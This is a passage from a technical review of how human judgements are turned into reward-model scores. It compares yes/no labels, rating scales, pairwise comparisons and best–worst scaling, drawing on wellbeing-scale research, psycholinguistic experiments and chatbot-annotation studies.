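Critics accept the mathematics but doubt that people use scales in the way the reversals require. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, re-examined the finding that Americans have not become happier as incomes have risen. Between 1973 and 2006, the shares of "very happy" and "not too happy" people both fell as income grew, but the "very happy" share fell faster. With equal steps between the answers, average happiness fell slightly. It rises instead if the lower step is more than 2.11 times the upper one. They grant that such a ratio may be plausible, but no spacing of the three answers makes the rise statistically significant. Bond and Lang got a significant rise by also letting happiness vary among people who give the same answer. Kaiser and Vendrik call this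 speculative because the survey contains no evidence about that variation.

*A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales* (Plant, 2024) argues that equal spacing is a matter of degree, and that it is the sensible choice for respondents who want to be understood. Someone who privately used a 0–10 happiness scale like the Richter scale, where each point meant ten times as much happiness as the one before, could expect to be misunderstood. After reviewing the evidence, Plant concludes that deviations from equal spacing are probably too small to overturn more than a few findings.

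In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) asked 1,127 adults in the United States and Britain to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then move sliders to show how far apart they had taken the numbers to be. They scored the unevenness of the spacing from 0, where all steps are equal, to 1, where a single step covers the whole range. The average was 0.174 among respondents who passed the attention and comprehension checks. Kaiser and Lepinteur also reproduced about 28,000 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. They could reverse the direction of about 25% of these estimates by assuming a plausible amount of unevenness, and about 60% by allowing any amount.

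Most findings keep the same direction under plausible rescaling, but their relative sizes are less secure. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that estimates of how much income would make up for unemployment varied substantially even with plausible spacing. Preference intensity also concerns relative size, and trade-off value is the same kind of quantity as their income estimates.

The replies also help much less with yes/no labels than with an 11-point scale. With two possible answers there is only one step, so the spacing can't be uneven, and Kaiser and Vendrik show that relabelling can't reverse a result. But this only guarantees the order of the acceptance rates. Acceptable outputs all get the same answer, however much they differ in intensity, and the survey evidence doesn't cover differences within an answer.

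Using medians instead of averages avoids part of the problem, because stretching the scale doesn't change which of two medians is higher. The religious letter still has the higher median after we double the negative utilities. But a yes/no label only records whether an output's median is above the threshold, and both letters' medians are, so they get the same label.

### A judge who never wavers

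Now suppose one expert labels every output, uses one threshold and never makes an error. She always accepts A and B and rejects C, so her labels contain no information about how much she prefers A to B.

A classifier trained on her labels will still produce intermediate confidences, perhaps 0.99 for A and 0.95 for B, because it estimates her line from a limited number of examples. If its estimate of an output's utility is typically off by v, its confidence is roughly F((u − t)/v). This is the formula for an acceptance rate with v in place of the noise in human judgements. The score gap between A and B therefore depends on the classifier as well as the answers. If more training data halved v, the gap would double, even though the expert's preferences hadn't changed.

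Confidence could still be a useful guide to quality if v is about the same for every output, since outputs far above the line are easier to classify correctly than outputs just above it. But a classifier will be less certain about unfamiliar material. An excellent answer in a language that is rare in the training data might get a confidence of 0.7, while a mediocre answer in English gets 0.95.

A confidence of 0.7 can therefore mean that 30% of people would reject the output, or that everyone would give it the same label but the classifier can't predict with certainty which one. Only the first kind of uncertainty is related to choice share, and a developer would have to collect several people's labels for the same outputs to tell the two apart.

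A model's confidence can be almost unrelated to how much human raters disagree. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) compared the two in content moderation and found a rank correlation of −0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. The model was often most confident about the sarcastic and coded comments that divided the raters. Using its confidence to pick out disputed comments was slightly worse than guessing, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.46. A simple logistic regression trained for the task reached 0.70, which suggests that a classifier trained on human labels can pick up some of the disagreement. The best method, which split the decision into narrower questions and measured how much the answers varied, reached 0.75.

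*Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2025) reached a similar conclusion using 29 models and 11 indicators of how difficult an example is. Indicators based on models did not necessarily match those based on people. Neither study asked people to choose between outputs, but both are reasons not to treat a classifier's uncertainty as a measure of human uncertainty.

### Standards that change with the prompt

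If people are stricter about some prompts than others, the threshold still cancels when we compare two outputs for the same prompt. But the labels may contain very little information about the gap between them. Suppose the noise is normally distributed, and judges accept A 90% of the time and B 60% of the time. If they lower their standard by 2 standard deviations, those rates rise to 99.9% and 98.8%. Among 100 judges, typically all would accept A and 99 would accept B, which is hardly any evidence that A is better.

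Changing standards can also distort what the classifier learns about the outputs. Suppose nobody cares how long an answer is, but judges accept 60% of answers to factual questions and 90% of answers to creative requests. Of the factual answers, 80% are short, compared with 20% of the creative ones. If there are as many factual answers as creative ones, judges accept 66% of short answers and 84% of long ones. A classifier that couldn't distinguish the two kinds of prompt would score long answers 1.0 higher, and we would wrongly predict that 73% of people prefer a long answer to a short one.

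Real reward models take the prompt as input, so the error should be smaller, but it will disappear only if the model learns the standard for each kind of prompt. Pairwise training avoids the problem because both outputs in a pair answer the same prompt, so the prompt's standard cancels when they are compared.

### The same difficulty with comparisons

Comparisons remove the threshold, but a Bradley–Terry model still infers the size of a preference from how often people choose each output. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the model converts this frequency into a difference in reward by fixing the scale of the logistic noise at 1. If 90% of people choose one output, the difference is 2.20, whether they prefer it slightly or strongly.

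Comparisons also don't measure how strongly the expert prefers A to B if she always picks A. The best-fitting gap between the two scores is then infinite, so the gap a developer sees depends on when training stopped and how strongly the training method discourages large scores.

Fang and colleagues note that Bradley–Terry can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap between scores, so a pair of letters that splits readers evenly between two strong preferences gets the same gap of zero as a pair that nobody can tell apart. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that this is a limit of the data and not just of the model. Anonymous yes/no comparisons determine only the average preference, so unless everyone agrees, no test that uses only these comparisons can tell lasting disagreement from near-indifference.

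Since annotators usually compare each pair only once, the reward model has to combine evidence from similar pairs. If human preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the scores then depend on which outputs the developer happened to sample. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove this. They first show that, with unlimited data, the best-fitting scores match each output's average success against the outputs it was sampled with:

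average of P(y preferred to z) = average of σ( r(y) − r(z) )

Here r is the reward, and both averages are over opponents z drawn from the same distribution as the training outputs. The formula guarantees that the averages match, but the prediction for a particular pair can still be wrong. Munos and colleagues prove that if the prediction for some pair is wrong, sampling the same outputs in different proportions can change the score gaps.

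For example, take a religious condolence letter, a warm secular one and a clumsy secular one. Sixty percent of readers want a religious letter and prefer it to either of the others. Ninety percent prefer the warm secular letter to the clumsy one. Setting the clumsy letter's score to zero and solving the equations gives:

| How often the clumsy letter is sampled | Score, religious | Score, warm secular | Predicted share preferring religious to warm secular |
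|---|---|---|---|
| As often as each of the others | 1.03 | 1.17 | 46% |
| One tenth as often | 1.27 | 0.94 | 58% |

The true share is 60% in both rows. With equal sampling, the warm secular letter gets the highest score because it nearly always beats the clumsy one. Making the clumsy letter rare reverses the order, although readers' preferences haven't changed. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) finds the same kind of reversal when annotators have limited attention. The Bradley–Terry fit still converges, so the developer gets no warning during training.

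Sometimes no set of scores can match the majority's preferences. Munos and colleagues describe three people who each rank three outputs consistently. Two of the three prefer the first output to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first, so the majority preferences form a cycle. If a developer samples all the pairs equally, Bradley–Terry gives the three outputs identical scores and predicts an even split for every pair. Munos and colleagues propose training a model that reads both outputs and predicts the choice directly. Its prediction for a pair doesn't depend in the same way on what else the developer sampled, but it doesn't score individual outputs.

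Acceptability labels have an advantage here. With enough data, a flexible enough classifier's confidence in an output approaches the rate at which judges accept it, whatever other outputs are in the dataset. This holds only if judges apply the same standard regardless of what else they have just read.

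## Psychological experiments on rating, ranking and yes/no judgement

Psychologists and linguists have studied how consistently people apply a standard, and whether yes/no answers, ratings and comparisons produce the same scores. Their experiments mostly use sentences, faces and single words, which are simpler than a chatbot's answers. But many people can judge each item, so researchers can measure how well the methods agree without relying on a reward model.

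### Thurstone's scale

Much of this work builds on an idea that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published in 1927. He assumed that people perceive each item with some noise, as in signal detection theory, and that someone comparing two items picks whichever seems better at that moment. People then confuse items that are close together more often than items that are far apart, so the choice share shows the distance between them. If the noise is normal and equally large for every item, then

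distance = Φ⁻¹(choice share)

in units of the noise in a comparison.

Suppose 76% of people find "She gave it to him" more natural than "She gave him it", and 84% find "She gave him it" more natural than "She gave it him". The distances are 0.71 and 0.99, so the first sentence is 1.70 above the third. Since Φ(1.70) is 0.96, the scale predicts that 96% of people would choose the first over the third, even if nobody has compared them. Bradley–Terry, which assumes logistic noise instead, predicts 94%. If the real share were 80%, the three sentences wouldn't fit on a scale of this kind.

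In *Using comparison judgments to study representations*, Langsford (2017) ran a test like this on 300 English sentences. People saw random pairs and either chose the more acceptable sentence or called the two equal. Langsford fitted a Thurstone model to one group's answers and used it to predict 5,000 answers from a second group. Of the second group's pairs, 89% had not been shown to anyone in the first. The model's top prediction was right 67% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. The model was also well calibrated, so answers with a predicted probability of 0.7 occurred about 70% of the time. This is good evidence that score gaps inferred from comparisons can predict choice shares for new pairs, but it doesn't show that gaps inferred from yes/no answers can do so.

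### Yes/no answers, ratings and free numbers

Weskott and Fanselow (2008), in *Variance and Informativity in Different Measures of Linguistic Acceptability*, compared yes/no judgements with two more detailed measures, a seven-point scale and magnitude estimation. In magnitude estimation, people see a reference sentence and then give each new sentence any positive number to show how acceptable it is by comparison. Some linguists had argued that only magnitude estimation could capture fine differences.

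One group of 48 German speakers gave yes/no answers and seven-point ratings for the same sentences, in sessions two weeks apart. Another group of 48 gave yes/no answers and magnitude estimates. Half of each group did the yes/no task first. The sentences differed in word order. German articles show who invited whom, so "that the pope has invited the sheikh" can also be written with the sheikh before the pope, though this order sounds less natural. A second experiment did the same with indirect objects, as in "that the monk has helped the hunter". Each word order appeared in eight sentences, mixed in with 96 others.

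To compare the methods, the researchers calculated eta-squared (η²), the share of the variation in the sentences' average scores that word order accounts for. The averages for magnitude estimation are logarithms.

| Method | Direct object: subject first, object first | η² | Indirect object: subject first, object first | η² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, first group | 94%, 54% | 0.953 | 93%, 62% | 0.910 |
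| Seven-point scale, first group | 6.33, 4.14 | 0.958 | 6.25, 4.33 | 0.924 |
| Yes/no, second group | 83%, 41% | 0.953 | 80%, 52% | 0.831 |
| Magnitude estimation, second group | 1.35, 0.52 | 0.981 | 1.26, 0.64 | 0.959 |

Weskott and Fanselow concluded that the three methods are about equally informative. When they repeated the analysis on each half of the participants, eta-squared fell by 9 to 26 percentage points for magnitude estimation but changed by no more than 3 for the seven-point scale, so letting people use any number seems mostly to have added noise. For yes/no judgements, eta-squared never fell by more than 8 points in the first group, but in one half of the second group it fell by 37 points in the first experiment and 40 in the second. The researchers left that result for another paper, but it suggests that yes/no answers from 24 people can be much less dependable than answers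 from 48.

Yes/no answers can work about as well as a seven-point scale because an average of many answers isn't limited to two values. The average of four answers can be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Each group gave 384 answers for each word order (48 people times eight sentences), so the average could take any of 385 values. As in the threshold model, the average is informative only because the answers vary.

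Weskott and Fanselow also warn that a smooth range of averages doesn't prove that each person perceives degrees of acceptability. In an earlier experiment by other psychologists, people readily rated some odd numbers as more typical than others, even though every whole number is either odd or even.

### Detecting a difference and measuring its size

Eta-squared measures how reliably a method detects a difference, not how large the difference is. The averages in the table provide a little evidence about size. In log-odds of acceptance, the first group's gap between the two word orders is 2.59 for direct objects and 2.10 for indirect objects, and the second group's is 1.95 and 1.31. The gaps are 2.19 and 1.92 on the seven-point scale, and 0.83 and 0.62 with magnitude estimation. The effect is smaller for indirect objects with every method, ranging from 67% to 88% of the effect for direct objects.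 Two effects are too few to establish much, but the pattern is what we would expect if yes/no answers roughly measured relative size.

Dillon and Wagers (2019), in *Approaching gradience in acceptability with the tools of signal detection theory*, argue that yes/no answers and ratings reliably show which kind of sentence is better, but not how much better. Suppose a safety warning improves a poor chatbot answer and a good one by the same amount. If raters treat steps at the bottom of the scale as smaller than steps at the top, the poor answer's rating will rise more, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that warnings matter more for poor answers. Adjusting for each person's rating habits won't fix this if most people share the same habit. Dillon and Wagers don't know how often this problem has misled linguists. They reanalysed one influential set of results and found that uneven steps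 did not explain them.

Just asking people to put a number on quality probably wouldn't give us trade-off value either, because trade-off value requires ratios. Magnitude estimation was supposed to measure such ratios, for example by showing that one sentence was twice as acceptable as another. But according to Dillon and Wagers, later experiments found that people can't make these judgements consistently, possibly because acceptability has no natural zero.

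### Four tasks and 300 sentences

*Quantifying sentence acceptability measures* (Langsford, Perfors and colleagues, 2018) compares ratings, magnitude estimation and forced choice on the same 300 sentences, but has no yes/no task. The sentences came from 150 pairs in a linguistics journal, each with one sentence that linguists considered acceptable and one that they didn't. Some participants rated sentences on a row of five buttons from "Bad" to "Good" (a Likert scale) and also chose between sentences paired at random. The researchers turned these choices into a Thurstone scale. Other participants did magnitude estimation and chose between the two sentences of a published pair.

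The analysis included 270 people who did their two tasks, played a spot-the-difference game meant to make them forget their answers, and then judged the same sentences again. Another 264 people did the tasks once. The researchers could compare each method's first results with a repeat by the same people and with results from different people. The correlations were high for every method, though somewhat lower between the two groups than when the same people repeated the tasks.

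The researchers also tested whether the difference between the two sentences in each published pair was statistically significant, and counted how many of the 150 verdicts changed on retesting:

| Method | Changed, same people | Changed, different people | Not significant at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likert scale | 11 | 17 | 24 |
| Thurstone scale | 12 | 18 | 31 |
| Choice within published pairs | 13 | 15 | 11 |
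| Magnitude estimation, adjusted for rating habits | 15 | 21 | 35 |
| Magnitude estimation, unadjusted | 18 | 28 | 44 |

All of these changes were in whether a difference was significant. None of the methods reversed a preference when all participants were included.

The most important result for reward models is the 0.95 correlation between Likert and Thurstone scores, which is about as high as when two groups of people used the same method. Average ratings of single sentences therefore gave nearly the same distances between sentences as a scale built entirely from comparisons. Langsford and colleagues conclude that the uneven steps of a rating scale matter little in practice when people judge sentences.

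However, the correlation partly reflects the choice of sentences. Half of them were included because linguists considered them unacceptable, and the Thurstone scores formed two clusters. If four fifths of the variation shared by the two methods came from the difference between the clusters, and the errors were the same size throughout, the correlation within a cluster would be about 0.79. This lower figure would be more relevant to reward models, which often have to compare two acceptable outputs, like answers A and B.

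Reliability was close to its maximum with about 100 participants, or 13 ratings per sentence. Choosing between the sentences in a published pair needed fewer people, but with small samples this method sometimes found a significant preference for one sentence and later for the other. Very few choices are enough when the difference is large. Langsford describes a study of sentences from the same journal, which found that if five people all choose one sentence, we can be 95% confident that over 75% of a large group would too. He also describes a 2017 experiment by Sprouse and Almeida that did include a yes/no task. Forced choice was the most sensitive of the four methods compared.

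### Choosing the best and the worst

In best–worst scaling, people see a small set of items and pick the best and the worst. With four items, these two choices settle five of the six possible comparisons, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. *You are an expert annotator* gives the usual way to score an item:

score = (times chosen best − times chosen worst) / times shown

*Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions* (Burton, Burton and colleagues, 2019) compared best–worst scaling with ratings from 1 to 9. In the first experiment, 389 adults judged the attractiveness of 30 faces both ways. The average scores from the two methods correlated at 0.99. Participants then ranked some of the faces in sets of three, and their own best–worst scores predicted these rankings better than their ratings did.

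Ranking is more like best–worst scaling than like rating, which could explain that advantage. In two further experiments, the researchers therefore assigned each person to one method and had them judge the same faces again at least three days later:

| Trait | Correlation between methods, group averages | Retest correlation for individuals, best–worst | Retest correlation for individuals, ratings |
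|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

Best–worst scaling and ratings can produce almost identical group averages even though one person's ratings are fairly unstable, because individual errors mostly cancel out in an average. Burton and colleagues estimated how closely one group's average judgements of trustworthiness would match those of another group of the same size. With eight people per group, the expected correlation was 0.82 for best–worst scaling and 0.78 for ratings. With 50, it was 0.97 and 0.96. The choice of method therefore matters most when there are few judges, or when a developer wants to know what one person prefers. Some of the advantage of best–worst scaling may come from repetition, since participants saw each face in five or six different sets but rated it only once.

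Children of five and six are also more consistent from day to day when they pick the most and least trustworthy faces than when they rate them. But best–worst scaling doesn't always give better group averages. When adults did the same task, their average ratings were slightly more reliable than their average best–worst scores.

The results for words are similar. Mohammad and Kiritchenko, in *Best-Worst Scaling vs. Rating Scale Annotation*, used both methods to measure how positive or negative 3,207 English words and phrases are. They tested each method's reliability by randomly splitting its annotations into two halves and checking how well the scores from the two halves agreed. Best–worst scaling with about three annotations per term was as reliable as the rating scale with ten, so it needed roughly 9,600 annotations instead of 32,000. Its advantage was largest with five or fewer annotations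 per term.

Mohammad and Kiritchenko point out that disagreement is useful in best–worst scaling. If annotators can't agree which of two words is more positive, the words get similar scores, as they should. But an item gets the maximum score of 1 if everyone picks it first in every set, so the score, like a choice share, can't show how strong a unanimous preference is.

### Response styles, drift and context

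Ratings are less stable partly because people use scales differently. Burton and colleagues note that many people avoid the ends of a scale, and that one person may give the top rating to the most attractive face in the set while another reserves it for a far more attractive face they imagine. Raters also have to remember how they used the scale earlier. *You are an expert annotator* (2024) observes that they may reinterpret part of it after seeing more examples.

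With yes/no labels, a response style is a strict or lenient threshold, and drift is a threshold that moves. Suppose that at a fixed threshold judges would accept answer A 90% of the time and answer B 60% of the time, with normal noise. If the threshold then varies as much as the judges' impressions do, the acceptance rates become 82% and 57%. The score gap, measured in log-odds, falls from 1.79 to about 1.2, even though the judges' opinions of the answers haven't changed. Direct comparisons avoid this problem because they don't use a threshold.

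Drift does more damage if it coincides with a change in the outputs. If all the medical questions are at the end of a long batch, when annotators have become stricter, a model may learn that medical answers are worse.

Researchers can partly correct ratings for response styles by subtracting each person's average rating and dividing by the standard deviation of their ratings. This adjustment reduced the number of changed verdicts for magnitude estimation from 28 to 21 when different people did the task. But it requires many ratings from each person, so it can't be used for someone who clicks thumbs up once. It can also remove real differences, since someone who gives low ratings may tend to avoid high numbers or may actually dislike most of the items.

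Weskott and Fanselow argue that even a yes/no answer is relative, because people judge each sentence against the ones they have just read. They also cite a magnitude estimation experiment in which changing the reference sentence changed the order of the results.

Comparisons have context effects of their own, since they can draw attention to a detail that would hardly matter if people saw each item alone. Langsford and colleagues give the example of "There are leaves burnt", which linguists consider acceptable, and "There are leaves green", which they don't. People who saw the two side by side preferred the second, perhaps because the sentences differed only in "burnt" and "green", and leaves are usually green. The first scored higher with methods that didn't show the sentences together.

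Comparisons also take more work. According to Burton and colleagues, comparing every pair among 50 faces would take 1,225 trials, whereas their best–worst design would need 50. New items are easier to add to a rating scale, because people can rate them without seeing any of the old ones.

Like pairwise labels, best–worst choices don't provide a zero point. Someone who trusts nearly everyone and someone who trusts nobody can rank the faces identically and get the same scores. Burton and colleagues suggest adding a question with a fixed meaning, such as whether you would lend this person money.

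### From many judgements to one label

The reliable group scores in these experiments are all averages of many judgements, but developers often have just one label for each output. In *How a simple increase in the number of items can enhance the reliability...*, Schoenmakers (2025) reports that estimates of how strongly a sentence's structure affects one person's judgements are only moderately reliable, but improve when the person judges more sentences.

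The German word-order results show how little one label reveals. In the first group, people accepted 94% of subject-first sentences and 54% of object-first ones when the object was direct. If one person labels a subject-first sentence and another labels an object-first one, there is a 43% chance that only the subject-first sentence gets a yes, a 54% chance that both get the same label, and a 3% chance that only the object-first sentence gets a yes. Most such pairs of labels therefore don't show that subject-first sentences are accepted more often, even though the acceptance rates differ by 40 percentage points.

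Weskott and Fanselow could average over eight sentences because they wrote them all with the same word order. A reward model has to learn which outputs are similar enough to average over.

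## People judging the same model outputs by rating and by comparison

Ratings and comparisons of sentences gave almost the same scores when averaged over many people. The two methods agree much less well on chatbot answers, each of which usually gets only a few judgements. In the best-known experiment, ratings and comparisons of the same answers led to different verdicts more than half the time.

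The experiment, from *Peering Through Preferences*, used answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model trained to follow instructions. It was the first large test of this kind on chatbot answers, although *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) had already checked ratings against two experts' comparisons of 400 pairs of conversations.

Thirteen crowdworkers rated 1,000 answers from 1 to 7, one at a time. Thirteen others compared the same answers in 500 pairs and could call a pair equal. The researchers combined three people's judgements of each answer or pair, then converted the ratings into comparisons. They also had the language model GPT-3.5 do both tasks for 42,000 pairs. They counted a tie if GPT-3.5 changed its choice when they swapped the order of the answers.

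| Result | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both formats favor the same answer | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Both formats give a tie | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Only one format gives a tie | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| The formats favor opposite answers | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Ratings and comparisons disagreed on 59.4% of the pairs judged by humans and 58% of those judged by AI. The paper's introduction swaps these two figures. In about three quarters of the human disagreements, only one format gave a tie, which is a much milder conflict than a reversed preference.

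Even so, the agreement is weak. Ratings and comparisons gave the same result on 40.6% of pairs, not far above the 33% expected by chance with the same proportions of ties and wins. When neither format resulted in a tie, the two favored different outputs about a third of the time, compared with half the time by chance.

Answers in a pair were closer in quality when ratings and comparisons favored different ones. Their ratings differed by 1.28 points on average, compared with 1.58 when both formats favored the same answer. People who compared the answers also split more evenly on the pairs where the formats disagreed.

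### How much do people disagree anyway?

Before attributing disagreement between ratings and comparisons to the format, we need to know how often people disagree when the format stays the same. The researchers compared a fourth person's judgements with those of the three-person panel. The fourth person's rating differed from the panel's by 1.08 points on average. For comparisons, agreement was 62.7%, counting cases where only one side called a tie as half an agreement.

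Scoring the two formats against each other in the same way gives 63.1%, with full credit for the 40.6% of pairs on which they matched and half credit for another 45.0%. The raters as a group therefore agreed with the comparers as a group about as well as one comparer agreed with three others. A second panel of three comparers would be a fairer baseline and should do somewhat better than one person, so the format may still matter. But ordinary disagreement between people could explain much of the 59.4% of pairs on which the formats didn't match.

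The same problem affects a follow-up in which people saw both answers and rated each from 1 to 7. These ratings disagreed with the separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs. The researchers concluded that people attend to different qualities when they see two answers together, but two groups doing the same task might have disagreed almost as often.

Differences between people can't explain why GPT-3.5's ratings disagreed with its comparisons, because the same model made both. However, it rated most answers 5 or 6, so 57.4% of pairs tied on ratings. In a smaller test, GPT-4's ratings and comparisons were inconsistent on 50% of pairs.

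*EuroExec* (2026) better separates the effect of who judges from the effect of the format, because the same experts both scored and ranked answers to business questions. When each expert's scores were converted to rankings, they agreed more closely with that expert's own rankings than different experts' rankings agreed with each other. Changing the expert therefore affected the rankings more than changing the format did, although experts who do both tasks together may try to be consistent.

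### Reasons for the judgements

In a smaller part of *Peering Through Preferences*, annotators explained their choices. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about peeling and gave a long list of rules. Alpaca wrote a short question about who peels oranges better and a longer story about two people sharing an orange, neither of which contained a blank.

The raters gave the short question 4, 4 and 5, and the story 2, 1 and 2, mostly because the story broke more rules. But two of the three comparers preferred the story. One thought it made more sense, and another found the short question boring in comparison. The comparers seem to have cared less about the rules because they saw both answers and neither followed the instructions.

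If this happens often, collecting more labels won't help, because ratings and comparisons would be measuring different mixtures of qualities. Those mixtures are hard to identify. According to the paper's abstract, raters reward dense answers while comparers care more about accuracy, but in this example it was the comparers who liked the denser answer.

In another example, raters gave one answer scores of 6, 7 and 5 and the other 7, 6 and 7, but people comparing the two preferred the lower-rated answer by two votes to one. With so few people, that could easily be chance.

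### Judging the same thing twice

Machine translation researchers had already measured how consistent people are at rating and at comparing. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) asked 16 students to rate 800 English translations of German sentences on a five-point scale. Another 14 compared the same translations in 400 pairs, with the option of stating no preference. A quarter of the pairs appeared twice. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

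| Agreement | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Between people | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Between people, adjusted for rating habits | 0.28 | not applicable |
| Within one person | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Between the most self-consistent people | 0.51 | 0.39 |

Neither format was clearly more reliable. People were more consistent with themselves when comparing, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The last row is only weak evidence that ratings are better, because it covers just eight raters, whose ratings were adjusted, and five people who made comparisons. It does show that people can be fairly consistent with themselves and still disagree with each other.

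The students found comparing translations slightly easier than rating them. Raters struggled to weigh different kinds of error against each other, and to score long sentences with a few essential mistakes. Those comparing struggled when two translations were similar or equally bad. Kreutzer and colleagues had chosen pairs that differed in quality according to an automatic measure, so comparing might be harder in a typical dataset.

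People aren't very consistent about chatbot answers either. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favored the same answer 68.0% of the time. They did so in 34 of the 46 comparisons (73.9%) where they had originally called one answer much better, and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it slightly better. We would expect this if people are less consistent about close pairs, but with so few comparisons the difference could be chance.

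*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found a smaller difference in a larger analysis. Strong preferences from some annotators predicted another annotator's choice only 3.65 percentage points better than weak preferences did. The analysis was limited to pairs where those first annotators all favored the same answer. A grade of "much better" is therefore weak evidence that other people will agree.

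### Do unstable ratings mean that people have no preference?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the judgements used to train reward models don't reflect genuine preferences. They sort responses into four types:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to say something.
- A constructed preference is one that people put together on the spot from whatever catches their attention.
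- A measurement artifact comes from misreading the task or not paying attention.
- A genuine preference reflects what someone actually values, though it may not be fully settled.

Ghafouri and colleagues take part of their evidence from PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which people rated chatbot answers with a slider. They found 683 cases where one person had rated nearly the same thing twice, and in 136 of them (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In 44 of the 136, the prompt, the answer and the chatbot were identical. The researchers classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine preference. One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

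These proportions describe only unstable ratings, because all 44 cases had gaps of at least 15 points. The classification also depended partly on whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it isn't surprising that all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk were classified as non-attitudes.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, made a similar check when they created the data, using cases where one person had rated identical answers to the same prompt. These usually arose because two versions of one chatbot had given the same reply. The two scores differed by a median of 1 point and a mean of 5.8, whereas different people's scores for the same answer spread over 35.4 points on average. So a person usually puts identical answers in nearly the same place on the slider, at least when they see them together.

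Some of the 44 unstable cases may each come from a single occasion. After the opening message, PRISM showed people two answers from the same chatbot side by side, and these could be identical. One case is a reply about investing money, given to the message "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice." Someone is unlikely to have typed this in two conversations and got the same reply word for word.

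According to *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026), people also had to choose one of the two answers to continue. The answers they chose had an average rating of 81.7, compared with 54.1 for the rest. Someone who saw two identical answers might have moved one slider up just to mark a choice, in which case the gap between the sliders would come from the interface rather than from a preference they had constructed.

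The paper also reports a much higher inconsistency rate for PRISM, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs. More than 26,000 of these pairs have identical prompts, far more than people would have typed twice in about 8,000 conversations. So the larger set probably includes different answers to the same message, which people have good reason to rate differently.

The other evidence is about how people rate reworded requests. In a dataset called PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent. In 70.8% of cases, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other, but in 16.7% they were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version.

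Nobody rated the same request twice, so we can't tell how much of this variation comes from the wording. Someone who doesn't know what boron does in a reactor could also misjudge one version, even with no doubts about sabotage. These are also ratings of harm, not choices between answers.

The evidence shows that some ratings are unstable, but it doesn't show that most of the people who gave them had no preference. The cause matters for training because averaging removes random variation, but not a consistent reaction to wording or a bias shared by many annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues found a bias of this kind. The more inconsistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated requests 13 points less harmful on average, so their yes/no labels would probably also be more lenient.

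### From a few judgements to many

The 0.95 correlation for sentences and the 59.4% disagreement for chatbot answers measure different things. The correlation is between averages of many people's judgments, on sentences that ranged from natural to ungrammatical. The disagreement figure comes from panels of three people judging pairs of answers that the same model wrote to the same instruction.

The number of judges alone can make a large difference. If errors are roughly normal, the 1.08-point difference between one person and the panel implies that individual ratings of an answer have a standard deviation of about 1.15 points. Suppose two separate panels rate the same two answers, using the same scale, and we compare their unrounded averages:

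| True difference in average rating | Same winner, panels of 3 | Same winner, panels of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58% | 97% |
| 1 | 75% | over 99% |
| 2 | 97% | over 99% |

When two answers are half a point apart, panels of three agree only slightly more often than chance, even when the format stays the same. Many of the Alpaca pairs were probably this close, since 40.8% of them tied on ratings.

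*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that averaging also makes ratings and comparisons of chatbot answers agree more closely. Annotators rated two answers on a five-point scale, then said which was better and by how much, with no option to call them equal. Individual annotators agreed only moderately about the comparisons, with a weighted kappa of 0.49 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But the average preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. For 93.4% of the strong preferences, the ratings differed by 3 or 4 points.

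That correlation is probably higher than it would be with separate groups, because the same people did both tasks in one sitting. Wang and colleagues also averaged only the three most similar preferences for each pair, which removed outliers.

Tied ratings explain another part of the disagreement. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A rating scale has few steps, so both answers can deserve a 3 even if one is a little better.

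AI judges show the same pattern. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had a Llama model with 70 billion parameters rate answers from 1 to 5, then compared the ratings with GPT-4's preferences. The ratings agreed with GPT-4 in 50.1% of pairs, tied in 42.5%, and favored the other answer in 7.4%. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) looked at pairs in which a GPT-5 judge gave both answers the same score but a reference judgement favored one. When the judge compared the answers directly, it picked the one the reference favored in 78.5% of these pairs.

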